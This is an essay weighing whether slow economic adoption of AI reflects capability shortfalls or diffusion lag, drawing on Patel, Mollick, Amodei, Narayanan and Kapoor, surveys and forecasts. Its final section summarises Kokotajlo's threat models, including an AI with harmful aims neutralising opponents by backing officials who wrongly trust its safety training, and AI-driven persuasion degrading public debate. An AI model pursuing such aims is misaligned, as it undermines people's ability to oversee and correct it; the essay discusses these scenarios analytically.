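Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, blames firms for the same disappointing results. In *Making AI Work*, he argues that today's systems offer larger gains than most people realise, but companies are not capturing them. He cites a study in which the share of American workers who had used AI at work rose from just over 30% in December 2024 to 40% in April 2025, while companies typically reported small to moderate gains.

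Mollick's explanation, in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, is that organisations depend on unwritten rules, bespoke knowledge and undocumented processes. Individual workers can use AI informally on their own problems, but extending that use across a company is hard when the company doesn't understand how its own work gets done. In a later piece for The Economist, summarised in Microsoft's *AI at work*, he names IT governance and risk-averse procedures as the main bottleneck. If he is right, premise 2 fails, because firms are missing out on profits from AI that they are badly placed to capture.

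Patel agrees that unwritten rules matter, and says people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs need. But new employees face the same unwritten rules, and after a few months of working there they know whom to ask and which form everyone ignores. Patel sees no robust way for AI to learn on the job like this. When unwritten rules stop AI but not a 23-year-old graduate, they are evidence that AI lacks a capability.

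I think Patel has the stronger argument about tacit knowledge in this exchange, though it somewhat weakens his opening argument. An AI can read the company's files in minutes, but if the important things aren't in the files, that advantage over a new employee matters much less than he suggests. The AI would have to learn the rest the way people do, which he says it can't do.

Patel has less of an answer on governance. A firm gives a new employee a login and a manager, and tolerates some mistakes. If its IT department won't let AI near the customer records, nobody learns whether the AI could do the work that requires them. A fair test would give a model the same access, feedback and six months that a new employee gets, and then see which of them has improved. Patel has tried something like this at his podcast, but a bank would restrict a model's access more than a podcast does.

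Fast adoption in programming doesn't show whether Patel or Mollick is right. Patel would expect it because the codebase makes up for the model's poor memory, and Mollick could expect it because software teams document their work unusually well. Both explanations predict that AI will spread first where people have written down what they know.

### Workers and tools

The comparison with hiring works only if AI can do the whole job. A firm can hire a clerk without rearranging its work, but if it buys a tool that does part of a clerk's job, somebody has to rearrange the rest.

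A wholesaler has ten clerks, and AI can do 60% of what each of them does. The firm could save six salaries, but only by reassigning the remaining work to four people, who may need different training. That could take years. Until then, an observer who sees ten clerks can correctly infer that AI cannot do a clerk's whole job, but would be wrong to infer that it cannot do most clerical work.

A commenter on *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* draws the distinction from experience. Illustrators may spend decades learning to get the most out of digital tools, but a customer can replace an illustrator in minutes. The commenter had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for a website, and expected to spend thousands of dollars and months of back-and-forth. When image generators became good enough, the commenter stopped looking for an artist that night. Premise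 2 holds here, as Patel says it should, for a buyer who needed nobody's approval and a product that completely replaced the artist's work.

So Patel has a good argument that no AI can yet take over most office jobs at a competitive price, and few people claim otherwise. Amodei, who mainly replies that diffusion will be fast but not instant, told him "I don’t believe we’re basically at AGI". Their forecasts differ on how long the missing abilities will take to build. In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might need another five to ten years. Amodei's hunch was one to three years for an AI that could do the video editor's job. Adoption figures have little bearing on this disagreement, and neither man based his estimate on them.

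Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He now thinks he underestimated what work involves, and he expects to reach the same conclusion in 2030, when AI will still need "X, Y, and Z". This is candid, but it also makes him difficult to refute, since he can attribute any disappointing revenue to a missing ability that nobody had thought of. (Believers in diffusion lag can likewise attribute it to unforeseen obstacles inside firms.) His bet on the video editor partly addresses this problem. If AI learns on the job as well as people do and firms still take a decade to use it, he was wrong about why they were waiting.

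If Patel is right, low adoption now is a poor reason to expect gradual change later. The lag would shrink just as the capability arrived, especially because copies of an AI that learned on the job could pool what they learned in every occupation at once. Patel does expect some warning, because competition pushes developers to release early, broken versions of anything new. But the warning would come from watching what those versions can learn, when most firms might still have no reason to buy them.

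## The case that slow adoption only postpones the effects

Amodei replied to Patel that the models' capabilities are growing exponentially and that their spread through the economy is also exponential, but follows with a delay. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which reached $100 million in 2023 and grew about tenfold in each of the next two years. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. If Reuters's figure of over $65 billion for the end of July is right, growth instead sped up to more than twentyfold a year.

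### The same product, months apart

Amodei's main example of the delay is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Any developer can start using it almost at once, so he sees no technical reason for developers at large companies to start later than those at start-ups. But start-ups and enthusiasts adopt it many months before, say, a large food company.

At the large company, lawyers have to review the product and the security team has to approve it. Someone has to explain to executives who don't follow AI closely why it is worth $50 million. Those executives then have to convince the managers two levels below them and plan a rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers. Someone also has to change access permissions and rewrite old software that gets in the way. Amodei says the model could do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to.

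A start-up and a bank can buy the same model on the same day, so a weakness in the model can't by itself explain why the bank waits. But the two companies may need different things from it. The start-up's code might be a year old and the bank's thirty years old, and a model that handles the newer code could fail on the older code. Some of the bank's delay would then come from a shortfall in the model's capabilities.

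Amodei doesn't attribute all of the delay to slow adoption. He told Patel that models still had to get better at operating ordinary software through a screen, and that this was holding back deployment. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of that skill, rising from about 15% to 65–70% in about 15 months.

### What is left of the disagreement with Patel

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years at 90%. His hunch, which he called more like 50/50, was that it would take one to three years, which means between early 2027 and early 2029. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later. He said it could take five years, though he doubted it would. On those estimates, the revenue would arrive between early 2028 and early 2034.

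His extreme example of a long lag is medicine. He says it took about a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine became available. He expects most of the economy to be easier than medicine.

Patel accepted that diffusion would cause "a slight slowdown", but he rejected the claim that AGI is basically here and only diffusion hides it. Amodei doesn't believe that claim either. If the country of geniuses existed, he said, "everyone in Washington would know it". Both men expect some lag once it arrives, and their only disagreement about diffusion is how long that lag will be. Patel expects it to be slight, while Amodei expects it to last one to five years.

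Amodei also thinks developers could earn trillions without solving continual learning, which Patel considers essential. Amodei argues that broad training, plus what a model learns within a session, may be enough, since a million tokens of text can take a person days or weeks to read.

### Unused ability in existing models

Some AI developers claim that existing models can already do much more than people ask of them. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. According to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Amodei said at a summit in February 2026 that even if AI development froze, "the economic impact could be much greater than it is".

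OpenAI argues that the overhang is widening, but it could widen without firms becoming any slower. Suppose firms give AI tasks as long as the best models could handle $L$ months earlier, and that this length doubles every $D$ months. Capability is then ahead of use by a factor of

$$\frac{\text{capability}}{\text{use}} = 2^{L/D}$$

OpenAI uses a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI models can handle. If firms lag 14 months behind, the best models could handle tasks four times as long as the ones firms give them. If the doubling time fell to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports, the same 14-month lag would mean tasks about 15 times as long.

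OpenAI measures use by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working out an answer. Among subscribers to its $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile generates seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees average 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries use three times as many as people in the lagging ones.

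These ratios show that use is unequal, but not that the typical user is missing out. A tax lawyer might ask seven times as many hard questions as her neighbour even if both were getting all they could from the product. OpenAI concedes that its measure is imperfect because it doesn't capture the most that AI can do, for which OpenAI relies on benchmarks. If benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, as they do on the shortfall reading, OpenAI is overstating the overhang too.

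OpenAI has better evidence from its business customers. Among people who use ChatGPT Enterprise every month, 19% have never tried data analysis, 14% have never tried the reasoning models and 12% have never tried search. Their employers have already paid, so neither price nor procurement can explain why these people haven't tried the features. But more than 80% of users have tried each one, so most very likely know what the product offers, though trying a feature once is very different from rebuilding a job around it.

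OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim. It published the figures alongside a programme of services for governments, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that greater use would chiefly benefit OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has described the same mismatch between powerful models and shallow use. The Decoder says Microsoft makes a similar argument, and adds that OpenAI would need much better agents to justify the prices of up to $20,000 a month it is reportedly considering. A company selling AI would rather blame disappointing results on how customers use the product than on the product itself. The claim may still be true, but OpenAI's usage figures can't establish it.

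### Economists who expect capable AI and ordinary growth

OpenAI expects AI to make double-digit economic growth possible. Most economists don't expect such growth, even if AI becomes very capable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and growth separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and economists at several institutions. Their results therefore show whether respondents expect the delay in AI's capabilities or in its effect on growth.

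The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate.

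Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios describing AI in 2030:

- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate:* AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days.

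The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, which puts the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%.

Their growth forecasts hardly moved. US growth averaged about 2.4% a year in 2021–25, and these are the median forecasts of annual growth:

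| | 2025–29 | 2025–29 if progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, economists had to assume AI that was cheap, reliable and better than people at most tasks. When they explained why it would add so little to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Given those assumptions, shortcomings in the AI are unlikely to explain the slow diffusion they expected.

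But the economists' forecasts don't look much like a delay either. If the effects were only delayed, growth in the rapid scenario should be picking up by 2045, when firms would have had 15 years to adjust. Between the two forecast periods, the economists' median for that scenario rises by only 0.2 percentage points, while the AI experts' rises by 1.6. The economists seem to expect either a very long lag or a lasting limit on what AI adds to growth. (A surge in the 2030s that had faded by 2045 would also fit, since the forecasts covered only the two periods.) Faster, Please!'s *The pause before the gale* calls a modest expert consensus reported in The New York Times "a bridge, not the destination". The AI experts' forecasts fit that description, but the economists' could just as well mean that AI's effect on growth stays modest.

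Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Agreeing on when very capable AI will arrive would therefore leave most of their disagreement about growth unresolved.

### When people are the slowest part

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) explains how strong AI could coexist with modest economic growth. He expects AI to raise annual growth by about half a percentage point, which he calls "very much a guess", and says none of his reasons depend on pessimism about the models. He gave the same estimate, a rise from about 2% to about 2.5%, in a keynote presented in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

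One of Cowen's reasons is that inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government, already make up a large share of the economy and will be slow to use AI well. That share tends to grow as other sectors become more productive. Another is that AI makes human bottlenecks matter more. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients still have to wait for regulators to approve them. Cowen also uses the "O-ring" model from economics, in which the worst performer sets the whole team's productivity. Once that performer is a person, he argues, most of the extra intelligence in a better model is wasted.

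The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports him up to a point. If AI makes a share $p$ of a job $s$ times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentioned to Patel. If AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Making the AI another ten times faster raises that only to 4.8, and no speedup of that 80% can raise it above five. But if the original model could do 99% of the job, the whole job would become about nine times faster.

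A better model adds little if it only speeds up the work AI already does, but a great deal if it takes over work people were doing. Cowen is convincing where the law requires a human decision, as in drug approval. But where people remain involved because AI can't yet check results or coordinate a project, a better model could remove the bottleneck.

Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar argument in response to a viral essay that imagined AI pushing unemployment to 10.2% by June 2028 (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption" (Citadel Securities, 2026), meaning that even if AI speeds up its own improvement, companies won't reorganise any faster as a result. He also argued that cost would limit adoption, because replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power and the extra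 demand would raise its price. Wherever AI became more expensive than a worker, firms would keep the worker.

The cost limit holds while computing power is scarce, but it weakens as manufacturers add capacity and models need less computing per task. As evidence on adoption, Flight cited the fairly stable share of working-age adults using generative AI every day at work. That share doesn't change when a daily user who used to ask for an email starts handing over a whole report. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (Offsetting Behaviour, 2026) suggests that new firms built around AI could also take customers from slow ones. A small share of workers could then account for a large share of sales, and the economy could change quickly even though few established firms had changed.

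Flight's sentence is true, but it doesn't rule out AI that speeds up its own adoption. AI that could rewrite the old software, fill in the security questionnaire and train the staff would shorten several of the delays on Amodei's list, but not the time a board takes to trust it.

### How long the lag can last

The claim that slow adoption merely delays AI's effects can be tested only if someone states when the delay starts and how long it will last. Otherwise, its proponents can explain ordinary growth in both 2030 and 2040 by saying that the effects are late.

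Amodei has done both. If the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 and developers' revenue is still below $1 trillion in 2033, he will have been wrong about the lag. His remark that the US government would know also makes it harder to claim later that the capability arrived unnoticed, although a developer could keep such a system secret for a while. OpenAI has committed itself to much less, since it gives no date for the end of the overhang and warns that the gap "may even widen". Cowen gives a figure of half a percentage point, but ordinary swings in growth could hide an effect of that size for years.

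Today's adoption figures can't be used to test Amodei's lag, which starts with AI that doesn't exist yet, but they can be used to test the claim that large companies are only months behind start-ups in using existing models. If that claim is right, whatever the models on sale in 2023 could do for large companies should have shown up by now. Yet nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Either those models weren't much use to most firms, as Patel would say, or the lag lasts years and Claude Code is an unusually quick case. The claim can't be tested if it is only ever applied to the latest models, because they will always be too new to judge.

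Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times is a fairer test. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 44% said their organisations were scaling AI and 37% reported a positive effect on earnings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026). All of these organisations could buy the same models. If lag is the main obstacle, organisations that began using AI in 2023 should report gains much more often than similar ones that began in 2025. If the main obstacle is the models, the extra two years should have made little difference.

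## The case that impact takes decades however fast capabilities grow

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer delay than Amodei's one to five years. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that the economy will take decades to absorb AI. The title has misled many readers about whether they expect AI to be transformative. In a July 2026 keynote, transcribed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. So he expects transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, but he thinks it will arrive as electricity did, through a long series of changes that mostly happen outside the companies that build the technology.

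### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Accounts of how technologies spread usually go from invention to products to diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide this process into four stages, which Narayanan illustrates with software in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Better language models | Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas |
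| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Developers have to make the model dependable enough to use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People have to learn what the tool is good for |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations and laws have to change, often many of them together |

A new model directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan thinks the fourth is the slowest. He says that it takes decades and has not really begun even in programming, where people took up AI early. He speculates that firms may one day have AI write their software in-house, and that software companies as we know them may disappear. No firm can bring that about by buying a licence. (His precedent is the factory, which took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors.)

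Some of these changes need many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks are obvious. Patel assumed that firms take profits soon after they become available, but no single firm can take the profits from changes like this.

Narayanan also argues that AI often speeds up a part of a job that isn't the bottleneck. Before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, deploying it and taking responsibility for it. Even if coding became instant, the whole job would be only 1.5 times faster, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). He adds that those two-thirds may grow as code gets faster to write, because there is more of it to specify and check.

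In law, the gains from AI may cancel out. AI makes it easier to file a lawsuit, which creates work for the lawyers on the other side, and both sides can end up busier without anyone getting better justice. More time won't turn this extra work into economic growth, so the problem isn't a delay. If many industries work this way, AI's effect on growth could stay modest permanently, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues seemed to expect.

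### Why a disappointing model doesn't help their case

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found it underwhelming. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that they predict slow timelines because "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough should therefore not affect how many people agree with them.

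Narayanan's argument resembles the lag reading with a longer lag, but he also accepts much of the shortfall reading. In the keynote he asks whether people who deploy AI without much success know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't. His team found that models' reliability had improved far more slowly than their accuracy. Yet he says in the same talk that AI's economic potential already exists and "is not gated by capability".

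These claims are hard to reconcile. A bookkeeper who gets the ledger right most days, but can't tell which days, lacks an ability the job requires. If AI has the same fault, limited capability is one of the things holding it back. Narayanan can fairly say that the other barriers would remain after developers made AI reliable, but he can't count unreliability among the problems that no model release will solve.

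### Learning on the road

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn from real use where mistakes have serious consequences and simulations are poor. In those areas, slow adoption delays AI's capabilities as well as their effects.

They contrast chess with driving. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* recounts that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could play chess better than any human in history after only three hours of training against itself. It could lose millions of games without hurting anybody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. A better system can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which engineers use to improve it again. But each round puts people at risk, so the operator can make it only somewhat bigger than the last. According to the essay, this process took more than two decades.

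Google began its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and started taking public passengers on freeways in November 2025. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. The project took eleven years to open its first area and a little over five years to add the other five. More money surely helped, but some of what Waymo learned in Phoenix must have carried over to the other cities.

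A rough calculation shows how caution alone can use up years. If a system covers $n$ miles without a fatal crash, the highest death rate per mile $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A new system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than that. If its operator drove 100,000 miles in the first year and tripled the distance every year, it would reach that total in the eighth year. But operators also look at minor crashes, which are far more common, and Waymo carried the public long before it had driven that far.

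By the same formula, the wholesaler needs only about 300 invoices without a mistake to show an error rate below 1%, and it may handle that many in a week. Rare and expensive mistakes, such as paying a fraudster, would take longer to rule out. Still, the need to learn from real use is a much better reason to expect decades of delay in driving or medicine than in bookkeeping.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. AI takes longer because it learns less from each example, and the group sees no reason for future systems to stay worse at this than people, or to stop at the human level.

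This is a good answer about learning, but it leaves out the need to check how well the system drives. A teenager can get a licence after a short test because examiners know from long experience how people who pass it later drive. Nobody has that experience with a new driving system, however quickly it learned. An AI that learned as quickly as a teenager would shorten the loop a great deal, but regulators might still want to see a record of many miles driven.

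### How fast AI is spreading

The two camps also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. AI Futures thinks it may be the fastest-spreading technology ever, while Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" that the speed of its adoption is unprecedented. They think people who cite rapid adoption are confusing it with deployment. A developer can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long or for what.

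Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than other well-known services. The comparison favours ChatGPT because Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. They add that ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users a year later, once the people who were curious about it had tried it.

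Looking only at the first year is also misleading. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. That figure includes ChatGPT's rivals, but it suggests that ChatGPT had not run out of potential users.

The guide's most striking number went out of date sooner. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-5 raised this share dramatically because it chose the model automatically. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. So the original figure described free users, and Plus subscribers were already at least seven times as likely to use the models.

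OpenAI's business customers have continued to deepen their use of reasoning models since then. A product change had removed much of what looked like users' reluctance, which suggests that the boundary between the second and third stages is less firm than it appears in the table.

But Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because sending harder questions to a chatbot isn't adaptation. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. AI Futures replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair for shopping, but the number of work hours in which people use the technology matters a great deal for labour productivity.

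Estimates of how many doctors use chatbots in their work vary widely. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures describe the same profession at about the same time, so the speed of adoption can't explain the sixfold difference. "Clinical decisions" may cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, and the studies may have reached very different doctors.

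In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer models are harder to check. Alexander and his colleagues at AI Futures make a better argument in reply, which is that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious adopters, and the most aggressive will set the pace. A doctor, for example, can open ChatGPT on a phone without waiting for the hospital to buy anything.

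Whether the boldest or the average adopter matters depends on the forecast. Economic output is the total across all firms, so a few bold firms change it only in proportion to their size, unless they take customers from the rest. AI Futures focuses mostly on three adopters (AI companies, governments and armed forces), any of which could do something drastic while the average firm is still testing a chatbot.

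### What Cotra and Narayanan agreed to watch

Ajeya Cotra drew the same distinction in April 2025, when she debated the essay with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She said Narayanan was asking when the last job would change, which depends on the most conservative adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. She feared that AI companies would use their systems almost entirely to speed up their own research, so the outside world would see few effects until late and then many at once.

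She also questioned whether AI must learn each job in real workplaces. Developers could train it on games, code and other simulated tasks, and the skills might transfer. She imagined that 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If a large law firm produced 10,000 usable examples a year, it would take one year to supply enough instead of a thousand.

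Narayanan agreed that successful transfer would count against his speed limit, and named several results that would change his mind:

- Developers build a real-world skill purely or mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- An agent does something like shopping or wedding planning reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. He didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
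- A general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works well straight out of the box by 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies begin to defer to their own systems across broad areas, letting them lead teams, make purchases and move significant sums of money.

Cotra set no such tests for herself, but she named transfer as one source of their disagreement. If models kept needing vast amounts of fresh data for every new job, her fear of a sudden change would be harder to justify. She looked for a good measure of how well models learn from few examples but didn't find one, partly because outsiders can't tell what data a model was trained on.

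She also suggested that models may be unreliable because they are bad at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. This bears on Narayanan's list of barriers, because if developers raised that one ability to the human level, they might not have to remove errors job by job. Narayanan replied that he thought a long period was most likely but not logically necessary, which is a much weaker claim than saying there is a speed limit.

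### Agreement until about 2029

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They found none and later published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They all think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it does now, with people still doing most jobs.

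The *AI 2027* authors and Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

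The two sides disagree about whether diffusion will take years or decades partly because they disagree about what kind of AI will spread. Both expect a tool to spread gradually, because workers move to the tasks it can't do and firms need time to build around it. A system that learned new tasks as well as people do could also take over the tasks those workers move to. Patel made this point by comparing capable AI to an employee.

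### Recursive self-improvement as the exception

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about whether their argument would hold if AI began to improve itself. In their April 2025 essay, they wrote that it held even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". In a footnote to the September guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of the main claim, telling his audience in Seoul that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

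Narayanan still doesn't expect it to put people out of work at once. A company could announce that its AI had built its own successor when the system had only tried thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked. At the other extreme, AI would have replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Narayanan expects early versions to bring large gains where a computer can check the result, as with speed and efficiency. He expects smaller gains in creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

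Even the extreme version would face limits outside the laboratory. Developing a medical treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. AI Futures answers that a superintelligent system could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might shorten approval, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes five years. A better AI could choose drugs that are more likely to work, so fewer trials would fail, but the first results would come no sooner.

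### What could refute the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is that a long causal chain separates AI capabilities from effects on society. They describe this as almost tautological to people who accept it, and it is hard to refute in that form. They also call the thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, so if AI transformed the economy in five years, they could say that people had chosen badly rather than that the thesis was wrong.

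Their more specific claims are easier to test. The joint statement sets the clearest condition. If developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade (by about 2035), the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan said in the keynote that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on its own, and handling high-stakes tasks. A hospital that let a general agent manage prescriptions without supervision would be a counterexample, provided the results were good over several years.

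Slow adoption over the next two years would be very weak evidence for any of these views, because both camps predicted it and Patel would too. Even slow adoption in 2032 would support Narayanan and Kapoor against AI Futures only if AI systems had become very capable by then. If they hadn't, the decades-long lag would remain untested, because nobody would know how quickly firms adopt AI that can do whole jobs.

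The test inside the AI companies could produce a result much sooner. These companies face few of the legal and organisational barriers that slow adoption in hospitals, and they know how to use their own products. Narayanan said that seeing them hand broad authority to AI would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

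## The case that AI research could be automated before AI spreads

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks the world could change irreversibly while AI is still rare outside the companies that build it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued against dating AI by economic growth, the measure Christiano and Cotra use in their definitions. He prefers to date it by the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this could easily come years before growth speeds up, though he accepts it could also come years after.

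Growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's capabilities, each with its own delay. They would arrive together only if much the same capabilities caused both and the delays were about equal, and Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect that. He lists ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- AI may acquire the skills for politics or war before it acquires the skills to speed up a whole economy.
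- The first very capable AI may be expensive. A political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser, but automating ordinary jobs takes AI that costs less than people.
- Growth requires new products and factories, and established firms defend their markets. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés took Mexico in about two years.
- An AI with harmful aims might only need to neutralise its opponents, for example by supporting officials who already believe that its faulty safety training worked.
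- A company or government that dismisses the risks could use AI to win the argument, even if the AI had no aims of its own.
- AI built for persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on how to make AI safe.
- Rival powers in a cold war could keep their best AI off the market.
- Destroying civilisation may be easier than enriching it. Kokotajlo counts dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could speed up world growth.
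- AI could accelerate research so much that far more dangerous inventions exist by the time the first useful ones have lifted growth above its usual 3% a year.

Only one of these has to happen, so a long list helps his case. But he gives no probabilities, and several items depend on AI having aims its developers didn't intend, which is a separate dispute.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear whose influence would prevail. World economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth accelerates, though Kokotajlo warns against relying on it heavily.

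In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could use each generation of AI widely before a substantially better one arrived. If firms need 14 months to put a new generation to work and generations are two years apart, growth picks up before the next one appears. But if generations are four months apart, three better ones arrive before the first has much effect. Slow adoption therefore makes Kokotajlo's scenario more likely, because it delays growth without delaying the point of no return, unless it also leaves developers short of money.

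### A single customer

Only the developer has to use an AI that does AI research, so the research can be automated without other businesses adopting AI. The developer trains a model and runs many copies of it on its own chips. The copies look for more efficient ways to train and run models, and the developer uses what they find to build a better model, which continues the search.

AI research faces few of the delays that Amodei described at large companies. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

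### When progress sustains its own acceleration

Even if AI did all AI research, progress might not keep speeding up. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Their paper examines when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips.

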